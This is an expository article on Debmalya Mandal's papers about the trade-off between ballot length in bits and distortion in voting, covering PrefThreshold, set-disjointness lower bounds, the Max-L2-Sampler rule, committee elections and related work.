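# Debmalya Mandal's work on distortion and communication in voting

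## Distortion and the number of bits in a ballot

Debmalya Mandal is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Warwick. He did his PhD at Harvard under David Parkes, then held postdoctoral posts at Columbia University and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. On his personal page, he lists social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, among his interests. On his university page, he also lists alignment, by which he means getting large AI systems to achieve desirable outcomes.

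Two of his papers concern how much information voters must give on a ballot for a voting rule to guarantee a good result. Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues posed the question and partly answered it in *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (2019). Mandal, Shah and Woodruff answered it up to logarithmic factors in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting* (2020), which means ignoring multipliers that are powers of log m, where m is the number of alternatives.

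Both papers belong to a framework called implicit utilitarian voting, which goes back to Procaccia and Rosenschein's *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (2006). They were writing about software agents, which usually assign an exact number to every candidate, even though an election uses only the order in which each agent ranks the candidates. Later work applied the framework to people. Each voter i has a valuation, a list of non-negative numbers v_i(x), one for each alternative x. These numbers are cardinal information because they show how much the voter prefers one alternative to another, while a ranking is ordinal information and shows only which one the voter prefers. The social welfare of an alternative, sw(x), is the sum of all n voters' values for it, and the aim is to choose the alternative with the highest social welfare without seeing the numbers.

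Distortion measures how badly this can go. For a voting rule f it is

d(f) = the largest possible value of [ max sw(x) ] / [ expected sw of the alternative that f chooses ]

where the maximum in the numerator runs over all alternatives, and "largest possible" covers every set of valuations that the voters could have. The expectation matters only if the rule involves a lottery. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that the rule always secures at least a fifth of the best available welfare. In Mandal's papers, as in most of this literature, each voter's values sum to 1.

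### A worked example

Suppose 100 voters choose among 10 alternatives by plurality, where each voter names one favourite and the alternative with the most votes wins. Every alternative receives 10 votes, and the tie-break favours *a*. The following values are consistent with those ballots.

| Voters | Value for *a* | Value for *b* | Added to *a*'s welfare | Added to *b*'s welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
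| 10 who vote for *a* and value all alternatives equally | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 who vote for *b* and care about nothing else | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 80 who vote for another alternative and like *b* just as much | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | | | 1 | 51 |

The winner has a welfare of 1 and *b* has 51, so the ratio is 51. In a large electorate, the ratio would be nearly the same if one extra vote for *a* broke the tie.

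Plurality's distortion grows as m² because the winner may have the support of only one voter in m, and each of those supporters may value it at only 1/m, the least a favourite can be worth when m values sum to 1. The winner's welfare can therefore be as low as n/m², while a rival that nearly everyone else likes as much as their own favourite can have a welfare of about n/2. In the general version of the example the ratio is m²/2 + 1, which is the worst possible. The winner's supporters value the rival no more than the winner, and because the rival has no more votes than the winner, the remaining voters together can add at most n/2 to the rival's welfare.

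Each voter in the table values their top alternatives equally (one, two, or all ten of them) and the rest at zero. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues proved in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) that, for any set of rankings and any winner or lottery over winners, some valuations of this form produce the worst case.

### Ballots as compartments

Much of the early work on distortion assumed a fixed type of ballot and looked for the best way to count it. In 2017, Benadè and colleagues observed that distortion could also be used to compare types of ballot, each paired with its best counting method. They proposed threshold approval, in which voters say whether each alternative's value to them reaches a stated threshold. Mandal and colleagues started from this proposal and asked why a ballot should use only one threshold, or thresholds at all.

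Mandal and his coauthors treated the whole voting procedure as open to design. A voting rule in their model has two parts. The elicitation rule determines the question that voters answer, and the aggregation rule turns the answers into a winner. Elicitation is deterministic if the question is fixed in advance and randomized if the rule chooses it at random. Aggregation is randomized if the rule chooses the winner at random. The model allows ballots that no electoral authority uses, such as PrefThreshold, which asks each voter for rough values of their top few alternatives.

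Mandal and his coauthors compare such different questions geometrically. A valuation is a list of m non-negative numbers that sum to 1, so it is a point in a fixed region of space. For three alternatives, the region is a triangle whose corners represent voters who put all their value on a single alternative. Any question with finitely many possible answers divides this region into compartments, one for each answer, and a voter who answers it reveals which compartment contains their valuation. Plurality divides the triangle into three pieces that meet at the centre, and a full ranking divides it into six. A longer interview also divides the region this way, because all of a voter's replies together count as one answer to one larger question. Distortion arises because a compartment holds many valuations and the rule must treat them all alike.

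The number of bits in a ballot is the base-2 logarithm of the number of compartments a voter can choose from. The communication complexity of a voting rule is the number of bits each voter sends, or the expected number if the rule chooses its question at random.

| Ballot | Possible answers | For m = 10 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (name one favourite) | m | 10 | 3.3 |
| Three favourites, unordered | m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 | 120 | 6.9 |
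| Threshold approval | 2^m | 1,024 | 10 |
| Full ranking | m! | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |

A comparison between two AI outputs has two possible answers, so it carries one bit. Even one exact real number requires infinitely many bits, so voters in the model cannot simply write down their valuations. The research question is how low any voting rule can keep distortion when each voter can send at most a given number of bits.

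The number of bits in a ballot is a rough measure of the effort it takes to fill in. Mandal and colleagues present it as a conceptual measure of cognitive burden, and a year later Mandal, Shah and Woodruff called it extremely crude, since people may find some answers easier to give even though they contain more bits. For example, ranking ten films may well be easier than deciding which of them are worth at least 0.15 of one's total enjoyment, although the ranking contains more than twice as many bits.

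### What rankings can achieve

Rankings are the natural benchmark because most of the earlier results concern them. With a deterministic winner, the best possible distortion from rankings is of order m², the same as for plurality, even though a ranking of ten alternatives carries 18 more bits than a plurality vote. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a 2021 survey of the field by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, gives a short proof. In its example, m − 2 of the alternatives share the first places equally, and each of the other two comes second on half of the ballots. If the rule chooses an alternative from the first group, its n/(m − 2) supporters may value everything at 1/m. If it chooses one of the two runners-up, the voters who placed it second may have given all their value to their favourite. In either case the winner's welfare can be as low as n/(m(m − 2)), while a runner-up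 that was not chosen has about n/4, because the voters who placed it second may like it as much as their first choice.

A poor aggregation rule can waste the information in a ballot. The Borda rule gives an alternative m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place and so on. Procaccia and Rosenschein showed that its distortion is unbounded. Suppose that half of the voters rank *x* first and *y* last, the other half rank *y* first and *x* last, and everyone ranks *z* second. With more than three alternatives, *z* wins. If every voter values their favourite at 1 and *z* at 0, the winner has no value to anyone, while *x* and *y* are each worth 1 to half of the voters.

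Choosing the winner at random can reduce distortion. Even without ballots, a uniform draw has a distortion of at most m, since the alternatives' total welfare is n and the draw secures n/m of it on average. In the worked example, this draw has an expected welfare of 10, ten times that of plurality. With rankings, the best achievable distortion falls to order √m. The harmonic rule, due to Boutilier and colleagues, comes close, with distortion of order √(m log m). Half of the time it draws an alternative uniformly at random, and otherwise it draws with probability proportional to a score of 1 for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place and so on. In *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024) achieved order √m with a rule that first looks for small committees that include a highly ranked alternative for as many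 voters as possible.

Boutilier and colleagues proved in 2015 that no randomized rule that sees only rankings can guarantee distortion below order √m. If √m of the alternatives share the first places equally, any such rule must select at least one of them with probability at most 1/√m. Suppose that alternative's supporters value it at 1 and all other voters are indifferent among all the alternatives. Its welfare is then more than n/√m, while every other alternative's is less than n/m. The rule's expected welfare is therefore at most roughly 2n/m, and its distortion is at least about √m/2.

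These bounds describe growth rates and omit constant factors that matter when there are few alternatives. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues computed the exact worst-case distortion, with up to five alternatives, of a family of rules that pick each alternative with probability proportional to its points. The exact figures were well below the general upper bounds and led to different advice about which rule to use.

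Rankings also use bits inefficiently. Mandal and colleagues note that threshold approval with a suitably random threshold achieves distortion of logarithmic order, far below √m for large m, and uses only m bits per voter, while a ranking uses roughly m log m. Distortion therefore depends on what voters are asked as well as on how long their answers are.

### Values that sum to 1

All of these bounds depend on the assumption that each voter's values sum to 1. Mandal and colleagues defend it as a "one voter, one vote" principle for cardinal preferences, because it stops a voter from outweighing others by expressing very high values. They also offer a second reading, in which voters may have values on any scale and the goal is to maximize the sum of voters' values after dividing each voter's values by their total.

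On either reading, the model leaves out differences in how much voters have at stake. A resident whose livelihood depends on which of ten road schemes a city builds has one unit of value to distribute, and so does a resident who will hardly notice. The model also cannot distinguish a voter who would be delighted with any of the ten from one who cares little for any of them, since both assign 0.1 to each. And if a new alternative is added, a voter who likes it must value the others less, even though those alternatives have not changed.

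Aziz, in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019), collected the arguments for the assumption. Some are about fairness, and one is about strategy: without normalization, a voter could gain influence by reporting larger numbers. He describes another as somewhat self-serving, which is that there is little hope of reasonable bounds otherwise. For example, if 99 voters rank *x* above *y* and one ranks *y* above *x*, that one voter could value *y* a million times as much as any other voter values *x*, and a rule that elects *x* would have a distortion in the thousands. With rankings alone and no limit on scale, a deterministic rule has unbounded distortion, and a lottery can guarantee nothing better than picking a candidate uniformly at random.

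Aziz also points to a guarantee that holds under any rescaling. If an outcome achieves 1/d of the maximum normalized welfare, then no other outcome makes every voter at least d times as well off and at least one voter more than d times as well off. This guarantee compares each voter only with themselves, so it avoids the old objection that different people's utilities are not comparable. However, it is much weaker. In the worked example, no alternative makes every voter better off than *a* does, because *a*'s ten supporters are indifferent, yet *a* has only a fifty-first of the welfare of *b*.

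Some results depend more than others on the assumption that each voter's values sum to 1. The rule of Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues also has distortion of order √m when each voter's values run from 0 to 1, and when every value is either 0 or 1. Other research replaces values with distances between voters and alternatives, treated as points in a space. Anshelevich and colleagues report that a deterministic rule can then use rankings to find an alternative whose total distance from the voters is at most three times the lowest possible, however many alternatives there are. When values sum to 1, the best deterministic rule that uses rankings has distortion of order m². Research on distortion without distances still most often assumes that values sum to 1.

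### One ballot for everybody

Mandal's model also requires all voters to answer the same question, and voters with the same valuation to give the same answer. The voting rule may choose this question at random.

This restriction excludes a solution that needs very little communication. *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* (Caragiannis and Procaccia, 2010; expanded into a journal article in 2011) kept the plurality ballot with its log m bits but changed how voters fill it in. Each voter votes for an alternative at random, with probability equal to their value for it. The expected number of votes for an alternative is then exactly its social welfare. In the worked example, the expected number of votes is 51 for *b*, 1 for *a*, and 6 for each of the other eight.

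Because the voters draw independently, chance variations largely cancel out in a big electorate. The distortion is constant once the number of voters is of order m ln m, and it approaches 1 as the electorate grows. For 10 alternatives and 100,000 voters, Caragiannis and Procaccia's bound is about 1.16. The two also proved that the independent draws are essential, since under any deterministic rule for turning values into plurality votes the distortion is again of order m². Suppose 1,000 voters all value *x* at 0.6 and *y* at 0.4. With independent draws they cast roughly 600 votes for *x* and 400 for *y*, so the totals reflect how strongly they prefer *x*. If they all followed the same deterministic rule, they would cast 1,000 identical ballots and the totals would lose that information.

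Mandal, Shah and Woodruff acknowledge this result and describe it as asking different voters different questions. They also cite work by Bhaskar and colleagues, who gave each voter a separate random approval threshold and reached constant distortion with a total number of bits that does not grow with the number of voters. They argue that giving every voter the same ballot is a natural assumption and the most common practice in real-world voting. The lower bounds in both papers apply only under that assumption.

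The defence is good for public elections, because few voters would agree to roll dice in the polling booth or to answer a different question from their neighbour's. It is less convincing for software. Caragiannis and Procaccia had in mind machines such as Mars rovers that must agree on a joint plan over a weak radio link, and these can draw random numbers with very little computation. Mandal and colleagues were more interested in human voters, but considered their model equally relevant to software agents.

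## A fixed question for every voter

PrefThreshold, which Mandal and colleagues introduced in 2019, comes close to the best possible trade-off between bits and distortion when every voter answers the same fixed question. It has two settings: t, the number of favourites each voter names, and ℓ, which determines how finely voters report their values. The procedure has three steps.

1. Each voter names their t favourite alternatives, in no particular order.
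2. For each of the t, the voter reports which of several ranges contains its value.
3. The rule replaces each report with the upper end of its range, counts zero for every alternative the voter did not name, adds up the results over all voters and elects the alternative with the largest total.

When t = 1, the ℓ ranges cover values from 1/m to 1, because a voter's favourite is always worth at least 1/m. The upper end of each range is m^(1/ℓ) times its lower end, so the ranges widen geometrically. When t is 2 or more, ℓ ranges cover values from 1/m² to 1, with the upper end of each m^(2/ℓ) times its lower end, and one extra range holds everything below 1/m².

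Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper gives the cost and the guarantee:

for t = 1: log(mℓ) bits, distortion at most of order m^(1 + 1/ℓ)

for t ≥ 2: order t · log(m(ℓ + 1)/t) bits, distortion at most of order m^(1 + 2/ℓ)/t

The proof bounds two errors and multiplies the bounds. The first error arises because the rule uses the upper end of each range. It therefore never underestimates an alternative that a voter named, and with t = 1 it overestimates by a factor of at most m^(1/ℓ). The second comes from the alternatives that voters leave out. A voter who does not name the best alternative values it no more than the average of the t they did name. Over all voters, these missing values add up to at most 1/t of the estimated totals of the other m − 1 alternatives, and none of those totals exceeds the winner's. The best alternative's welfare is therefore at most (m + t − 1)/t times the winner's estimated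 total. For t = 1, the two factors multiply to m · m^(1/ℓ). For larger t, the lowest range needs separate treatment, since a value in it may be zero. The winner's estimated total is at least tn/m², and the lowest range contributes at most n/m² of it, so the bound grows by at most a further factor of 2.

Different settings give very different ballots:

| Favourites named (t) | ℓ | Bits | Order of distortion |
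|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (plurality) | log m | m² |
| 1 | 2 | log m + 1 | m√m |
| 1 | log m | log m + log log m | m |
| √m | log m | order √m log m | √m |
| m | log m | order m log log m | constant |

Adding one bit to a plurality ballot lowers the distortion from m² to m√m. With t = √m, the rule matches the best distortion a lottery can achieve with full rankings, but it is deterministic and uses far fewer bits. With t = m, voters place every alternative in a range, and distortion stays constant however many alternatives there are. For 100 alternatives and ℓ = 7, this last ballot takes 300 bits, compared with 525 for a ranking. Its distortion is provably below 4, while any deterministic rule that uses only rankings of 100 alternatives has a distortion of more than 2,400. For ten alternatives, the two ballots are about equally long.

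### The worked example again

With t = 1 and ℓ = 2, the two ranges for ten alternatives meet at 1/√10, or about 0.316. Voters now name their favourite and say whether it is worth more than about a third of their total value. In the earlier example, *a* won a ten-way tie under plurality with a welfare of 1, against 51 for *b*. The ten supporters of *a* value it at 0.1, so they choose the lower range and *a* gets an estimated total of 3.2. Each of the other nine alternatives has ten supporters who value it at 0.5 or 1, so they choose the upper range and it gets an estimated total of 10.

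Alternative *a* now loses, but *b* still ties with the other eight because 0.5 and 1 fall in the same range. The worst tie-break elects an alternative with welfare 6, so the ratio is 51/6 = 8.5.

The rule's distortion is higher than 8.5, since other valuations give a higher ratio. Suppose all 100 voters choose the lower range. The extra bit then doesn't separate the alternatives, and *a* can win the tie again with a welfare of 1. If the other 90 voters value *b* at 0.316 each, the ratio is about 29. The proof shows that the rule's distortion is at most 31.6, whereas plurality's can reach 51.

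### Could people fill it in?

Reviewers of Mandal and colleagues' paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS disagreed about how natural the ballot is. One thought it could work in practice as two simple questions, asking voters to name their favourites and then rate each one. Another found the rule desirable but thought it might seem bizarre to ask voters to map their utility to buckets.

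The two-question version is simpler than what the theorem requires. On a rating scale, voters usually report how good something is, but in PrefThreshold they report its share of their total value, on a scale whose steps are multiples of one another. A voter who likes all ten alternatives very much should choose the lower range for their favourite, but many probably would not.

The more favourable reviewer also complained that the paper did not discuss strategic voting. With t = 1, voters who want their favourite to win can only gain by choosing the highest range, whatever their real values. If they all do so, every vote counts the same and the rule becomes plurality again.

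### The limits at log m bits

With m alternatives, a plurality ballot uses log m bits. Theorem 3 of the 2019 paper by Mandal and colleagues shows that a deterministic rule has unbounded distortion if its ballots use fewer. Consider voters who put all their value on one alternative. There are m such valuations but fewer than m possible answers, so for some pair of alternatives *x* and *y*, a voter who values only *x* gives the same answer as a voter who values only *y*. Suppose every voter gives that answer. If the rule elects *x*, the voters may all have wanted *y*, and if it elects any other alternative, they may all have wanted *x*. In both cases the winner would be worth nothing to any voter.

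By Theorem 4, no ballot of exactly log m bits improves on plurality's m² distortion by more than a constant factor. The proof uses the same idea, now with m compartments. A rule with bounded distortion must put each type of single-minded voter in a different compartment, so each compartment belongs to one alternative. Every other voter must fall in the compartment of an alternative that they value above zero. Mandal and colleagues then consider voters who value m/5 alternatives at 5/m each, and voters who divide their value equally between two alternatives. By counting compartments, they show that an adversary can spread the answers so that the winner has only about n/m supporters, who each value it at 5/m, while about a fifth of voters value some rival at 1/2.

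According to the theorem, even if the voting rule can use randomness, no ballot of log m bits can bring distortion below order m, which choosing an alternative uniformly at random achieves without any ballots. This is correct for plurality, for which the paper gives a short separate proof. If all alternatives receive equally many votes, at least one wins with probability at most 1/m, and every voter may like that alternative as much as their own favourite.

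For ballots in general, the statement is slightly too strong. Its proof again assumes that single-minded voters with different favourites must answer differently, but a rule with a random winner can have bounded distortion even if they do not. Suppose the ballot sorts the alternatives into g fixed groups of equal size, and each voter reports roughly what share of their value falls in each group. The rule picks the group with the highest total and draws one of its m/g members at random. The best alternative is worth no more than its whole group, and the drawn member provides on average g/m of the chosen group's welfare, so the distortion is of order m/g. If voters round each share down to a multiple of 1/(4g), their reports need only a constant number of bits per group. A ballot of log m bits can therefore cover a number of groups proportional to log m, which gives distortion of order m/log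 m. This improves on the blind draw by only a logarithmic factor, but the general lower bound of 2020 implies that no fixed question with log m bits can do better by more than a constant factor.

### Voting as a way to find a shared element

To cover every level of distortion, Mandal and colleagues borrowed a problem called multi-party set disjointness. Each of p players holds a set of elements that the others cannot see. The players must determine whether their sets overlap by writing as few bits as possible on a blackboard that everyone can read. In the standard version, they know in advance that either no two sets overlap, or all the sets share exactly one element and do not otherwise overlap. This is called the unique intersection promise.

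This problem is linked to voting because a good voting rule can find the shared element. Each element becomes an alternative, and each player represents an equal share of the voters, who divide their value equally among the elements of that player's set. Suppose there are 12 alternatives, 100 voters and four players with three elements each. An alternative in only one set has a welfare of 25/3, or about 8.3, while an alternative in all four has 100/3, or about 33.3. A rule with distortion 2 must achieve an expected welfare of at least half of that, or about 16.7, so it has to elect the shared alternative at least a third of the time.

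The players can use any voting rule with distortion d in this way if p = 2d. In the model, every voter answers the same question, and voters with the same valuation must give the same answer. All the voters behind a player have the same valuation, so the player can write down one answer for all of them. If a ballot has C bits, the players write pC bits in total. They can then run the rule's lottery over winners about p times on the same answers, and after each draw two players say whether their sets contain the winner. If the sets share an element, one of the draws will almost certainly pick it. A voting rule with very short ballots would therefore let the players solve set disjointness with very little communication.

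The difficulty of set disjointness thus limits how short the ballots can be. Gronemeier (2009), in *Asymptotically Optimal Lower Bounds on the NIH-Multi-Party Information Complexity…*, proved that p players with sets drawn from m elements need at least order m/p bits in total, even if they may occasionally err. This improved the best earlier bound by a factor of log p. Mandal and colleagues extended the result to sets of a fixed size so that every voter's values would sum to 1. The total pC must then be at least order m/p, so C must be at least order m/p². Since p = 2d, each voter must send at least order m/d² bits.

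PrefThreshold needs roughly m/d bits to achieve distortion d, so the upper and lower bounds from 2019 differed by a factor of about d, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

### From m/d² to m/d

A better analysis of the same problem could not have closed the gap, because Gronemeier's bound is already optimal. The promise makes the players' task too easy for a higher bound to hold. The first player can write out their own set, which has only about m/p elements, and the second player can check it for an overlap, which must exist if all the sets share an element. The other players need not write anything. Yang and Zhang (2023) later found simpler proofs of the bound in *Lifting Theorems Meet Information Complexity*.

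Mandal, Shah and Woodruff therefore made the players' task harder by weakening the promise. In their version, if the sets are not all disjoint, some element belongs to at least a fixed fraction of them (1/76 in their proof), and there may be other overlaps. They call this the substantial intersection promise. Comparing two sets is no longer enough, since most players may not hold the shared element. Under this promise, they proved that any deterministic method requires at least m bits in total, compared with the old bound of order m/p.

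If the players write fewer than m bits, there are fewer than 2^m possible records on the blackboard, so many of the ways in which the sets can be disjoint must produce the same record. If two combinations of sets produce the same record, swapping the second player's sets between them also produces that record.

For a record that fits so many disjoint inputs, at least a quarter of the players must each have possible sets that together cover at least 1/19 of the elements. By averaging, some element is therefore in a possible set for at least 1/76 of all players. If each of those players receives a possible set that contains this element, the input has a substantial overlap but produces the same record as a disjoint one, so the players cannot distinguish the two.

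The reduction to voting then works much as before, with the number of players, p, still proportional to d. Once the players have written their ballots, everyone can work out the probability with which the rule would elect each alternative. To detect an overlap, each player adds up these probabilities over their own set and writes down a rounded total. If the sets are disjoint, the exact totals sum to at most 1. If they overlap substantially, the totals sum to at least 2 under any rule with distortion d. This check takes only order p bits, so nearly all of the required m bits must come from the ballots. Each of the p ballots needs at least order m/p bits, which is order m/d because p is proportional to d.

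PrefThreshold achieves distortion of order d with order (m/d) · log(d log m) bits, so it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This is still the best known result for a fixed question. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, cites it as evidence that a short, carefully designed message can produce lower distortion than a much longer ranked ballot.

Ebadian and Shah (2025), in *Every Bit Helps*, limited the number of values that voters report but not their precision, which changes the tradeoff between communication and distortion. If each voter gives a ranking and the exact values of a fixed number λ of alternatives, a voting rule can achieve distortion of order m^(1/λ). Two exact values are enough for order √m, and three for the cube root of m.

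The m/d bound also limits how much choosing the winner by lottery can help when the question is fixed. The bound holds even for rules that use a lottery, and PrefThreshold comes within a logarithmic factor of it without one. A lottery can therefore save at most a logarithmic factor in ballot length if the designer can choose any ballot. With rankings, by contrast, a lottery reduces distortion from order m² to √m, because it compensates for information that rankings leave out. Drawing the question itself at random helps far more, lowering the requirement to about m/d³ bits.

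## Random questions and several winners

In 2019 it was unclear whether choosing the question at random could shorten ballots much. Mandal and colleagues had one rule that chose it at random, RandSubset, which picks s of the m alternatives and runs another voting rule on only those. A voter's values for the s alternatives need not sum to 1, so each voter also reports roughly how much of their total value the subset holds, by choosing one of about log(4m) ranges. The rule uses these reports to weight the ballots, because otherwise a voter who cares only about alternatives outside the subset would count as much as one whose favourites are all in it.

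A random subset of s of the m alternatives contains the best one with probability s/m, and the distortion is at most 4m/s times that of the inner rule on s alternatives. With PrefThreshold as the inner rule, voters can send order t log log t + log log m bits for a distortion of order m/t. PrefThreshold alone needs order t log(m log m/t) bits, so the saving is at most logarithmic. If the winner may be random, a fixed question does at least as well, because the ballot that sorts alternatives into t fixed groups also gives distortion of order m/t with order t bits.

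The lower bound for random questions left much more room for improvement. In the set disjointness argument for a fixed question, p = 2d players write their ballots once and then rerun the lottery over winners about p times. If the question is random, the players may draw one whose answers never lead to the shared element, so they need a new question and new ballots for every attempt. With C bits per ballot, p players making about p attempts send about p²C bits in total, which must be at least order m/p. Each voter must therefore send at least order m/d³ bits. The best rule known in 2019 needed about m/d, which is larger by a factor of d².

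### Adding up sketches

Mandal, Shah and Woodruff closed this gap in 2020 with a rule called Max-L2-Sampler, which achieves distortion of order d with order (m/d³) log³m bits. It uses linear sketches, a tool from the study of data streams. A linear sketch is a short list of weighted sums of a long list of numbers. Suppose each voter reports their total value for alternatives 1, 4 and 7 minus their total value for 2 and 5. Adding up these reports gives the same combination of the alternatives' social welfare. The voters' sketches therefore add up to a sketch of the welfare totals, although no voter has revealed a full valuation.

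The sketch lets the rule draw an alternative with probability proportional to the square of its welfare. Dividing each alternative's welfare by the square root of an independent exponential random number and choosing the largest result gives these probabilities. The paper's pseudocode omits the square root, and without it the probabilities would be proportional to welfare itself. The random numbers are part of the question, so every voter can apply them to their own values before sketching. The rule needs only enough of the sketch to identify the largest result.

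The full procedure is as follows.

1. The rule publishes the random numbers for 4m/d³ independent sketches. Publishing them costs nothing in this model, which counts only what voters send.
2. Each voter rounds their values to multiples of 1/(128m³) and sends all the sketches.
3. The rule adds up the sketches and obtains from each one an alternative and an estimate of its welfare, correct to within a factor of 2.
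4. It elects the alternative with the highest estimate. If any of the draws fails, which happens with probability at most 1/4, it elects an arbitrary alternative.

In the worked example with ten alternatives, *b* has a welfare of 51, *a* has 1 and the other eight have 6 each. A single draw picks *b* with probability 51²/2,890, or 90 percent. The expected welfare is about 46.5, so the ratio is 1.1, compared with 51 under plurality and 8.5 under the two-range version of PrefThreshold.

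The proof that distortion is of order d has two cases. In the first, the best alternative accounts for at least 3d²/(4m) of the sum of the squared welfares. It is then drawn at least 3/d times on average in 4m/d³ draws, and at least once with probability at least 1/d. When it is drawn, the winner's estimate is at least as high as the best alternative's, and this alone gives about 1/(4d) of the best welfare in expectation.

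If the best alternative accounts for less than that, an ordinary draw is good enough. Alternatives whose squared welfare is below W/(2m) together account for at most half of W, so at least half of the time a draw has a squared welfare of W/(2m) or more. In those cases, the best alternative's squared welfare is less than 3d²/2 times that of the drawn alternative, so its welfare is less than 1.23d times as large.

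Squaring the welfare makes the rule more likely to draw the best alternative. If the rule drew alternatives in proportion to welfare rather than its square, the same two cases would require on the order of m/d² draws.

The paper is inconsistent about whether this rule picks its winner at random. Its third section describes the aggregation as deterministic, but its closing discussion lists the rule among those with randomized aggregation. The pseudocode supports the deterministic description, because it uses random numbers only in the question and afterwards just adds, compares and takes medians. The m/d³ bound therefore doesn't require choosing the winner at random, and neither does the m/d bound with a fixed question.

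### How much randomness gains

Random questions reduce the communication needed for distortion d from roughly m/d to m/d³, a saving of a factor of d². This factor is constant when d is constant but grows without limit when d grows with m. Mandal and colleagues were therefore correct in 2019 that randomization cannot significantly help when the goal is near-constant distortion, and Mandal, Shah and Woodruff were also correct when they reported a significant benefit a year later. When d is of order m^(1/3), a constant number of draws is enough, and voters send order log³m bits. Full rankings take far more bits and cannot bring distortion below order √m.

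At constant distortion, a fixed question can match the lower bound without any logarithmic factor. If voters round each value down to a multiple of 1/(4m), the rule underestimates each alternative's welfare by less than n/(4m). The best alternative has a welfare of at least n/m, so the alternative with the highest estimate has at least three quarters of the best welfare. The number of possible ballots is small enough that each can be encoded in about 3.6m bits, and even a random question requires order m bits. Random questions therefore have no asymptotic advantage at constant distortion when choosing a single winner, which settles that case of a question Mandal, Shah and Woodruff left open.

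For realistic numbers of alternatives, the logarithmic factors outweigh the gain. With m = 1,000 and d = 5, m/d is 200 and m/d³ is only 8, but log³m is about 990. Ignoring constants, the sampler needs about 7,900 bits and PrefThreshold about 1,100. The constants in the sampler's proof also multiply d by about 12, so the guaranteed distortion is about 60. The rounded ballot from the previous paragraph takes about 3,600 bits and guarantees a distortion of 4/3. With a million alternatives and d = 100, m/d is 10,000, m/d³ is 1 and log³m is about 7,900, so the sampler could start to save bits at roughly this size.

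### Electing a committee

Mandal, Shah and Woodruff also studied elections with k winners. Each voter values a committee as much as their favourite member of it, which suits committees whose members are substitutes, such as representatives in a council. Distortion is measured against the best committee of the same size. The required number of bits falls to m/(kd) with a fixed question and m/(kd³) with a random one, up to logarithmic factors.

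Larger committees were not obviously easier, because a larger committee gives voters more value but the best committee of that size improves too. If half of the voters want only *x* and the other half want only *y*, the best single winner satisfies half of them, while the best pair satisfies everyone. Earlier bounds for rankings left this question open. With a lottery over committees, the best upper bound on distortion rose with √k until k was about m^(1/3), then fell.

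The rule for a fixed question shows why a larger committee helps. It sorts values into ranges whose limits double, and voters by how many alternatives they have in a given range. Some combination of value range and number of alternatives accounts for a sizeable share of the best committee's welfare. If voters have more than about m/(kd) alternatives in that range, a random committee of k includes one of those alternatives with probability of order 1/d, and nobody needs to send anything. If voters have fewer, they can send a short list of them. A larger k lowers the cut-off and so shortens the lists. The right combination is not known in advance, so the rule picks one at random, which adds another logarithmic factor.

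With a random question, the rule shortens the lists further in two steps. It first publishes a random subset that keeps about one alternative in d, and each voter then drops most of what remains of their list. The second step should differ between voters, but in this model, voters with the same valuation must give the same answer. Each voter therefore computes an identification number from their list and uses it to select one of many published sets of random choices. Voters with different lists almost always get different numbers.

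The committee results need even more alternatives than the single-winner results before they become informative. The theorem for a fixed question assumes that d is at least 144 log⁴m, which is about 1.4 million for 1,000 alternatives, whereas a committee drawn at random has a distortion of at most 1,000/k. This minimum value of d first falls below m at about 65 million alternatives. For random questions, the bound on the number of bits includes a factor of log²¹m.

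### Bits and mental effort

Voters could not fill in a Max-L2-Sampler ballot by hand. With ten alternatives, a voter would have to know each value to the nearest 1/128,000, multiply it by published random numbers and add up the results in a table. A phone could do the arithmetic, but the voter would still have to supply all ten values, so the short message saves bandwidth without reducing the thought required. It would also be hard for voters to check what their ballot records.

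Mandal, Shah and Woodruff conceded that bits are a crude measure of mental effort and called for more realistic ones. In *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, Kempe (2019) pointed out that a voter may have to work out a full ranking before they can compute even a short message. He also questioned whether people have numerical values to report. Software agents in an economic setting can probably compute theirs, but he thought it much less realistic to expect this of people choosing between politicians. If he is right, human voters could not fill in the short ballots in either of Mandal's papers, because all of them depend on numerical values.

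### Rankings with a few numbers added

Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, measured effort by the number of numerical questions. Voters first rank all the alternatives, which doesn't count as effort, and then each gives a few values. They may also answer comparison questions, such as whether one film is worth at least twice as much to them as another. The questions can differ between voters and depend on earlier answers.

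Under their main rule, each voter reports the value of their favourite alternative. A binary search then finds the last alternative in the voter's ranking worth at least a given fraction of that value, which takes about log m questions per voter. The rule credits every alternative down to that point with the value of that last alternative. One such cut-off gives distortion of order √m, the best that a lottery can achieve with rankings alone. With about log m cut-offs, and so order log²m questions per voter, distortion is constant.

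These guarantees do not require values to sum to 1, and they still hold when answers are wrong by a constant factor, which makes them more plausible for people than an exact sketch. They do require a complete ranking, which contains about 8,500 bits for 1,000 alternatives. Amanatidis and colleagues consider their work complementary to Mandal's, and bounds from one model do not carry over to the other. A single question in Mandal's model can cover the values of many alternatives at once, but the model also counts the bits needed to communicate a ranking.

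They conjectured that a constant number of questions would be enough for distortion of order √m, and that order log m questions would be enough for constant distortion, as Anshelevich and colleagues reported in their survey. For the related task of matching n people to n items, Amanatidis and colleagues achieved distortion of order √n in 2024 with two questions per person. Ebadian and Shah generalized this to order n^(1/λ) with any constant number λ of questions.

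### Voters and candidates in a space

Kempe asked Mandal's question in the model that uses distances instead of values. Each voter knows only their ranking of the m candidates and sends b bits about it. If all voters use the same encoding and vote once, any deterministic rule has a distortion of at least (2m − 4)/b − 1, which is about 199 for 1,000 candidates and ten bits.

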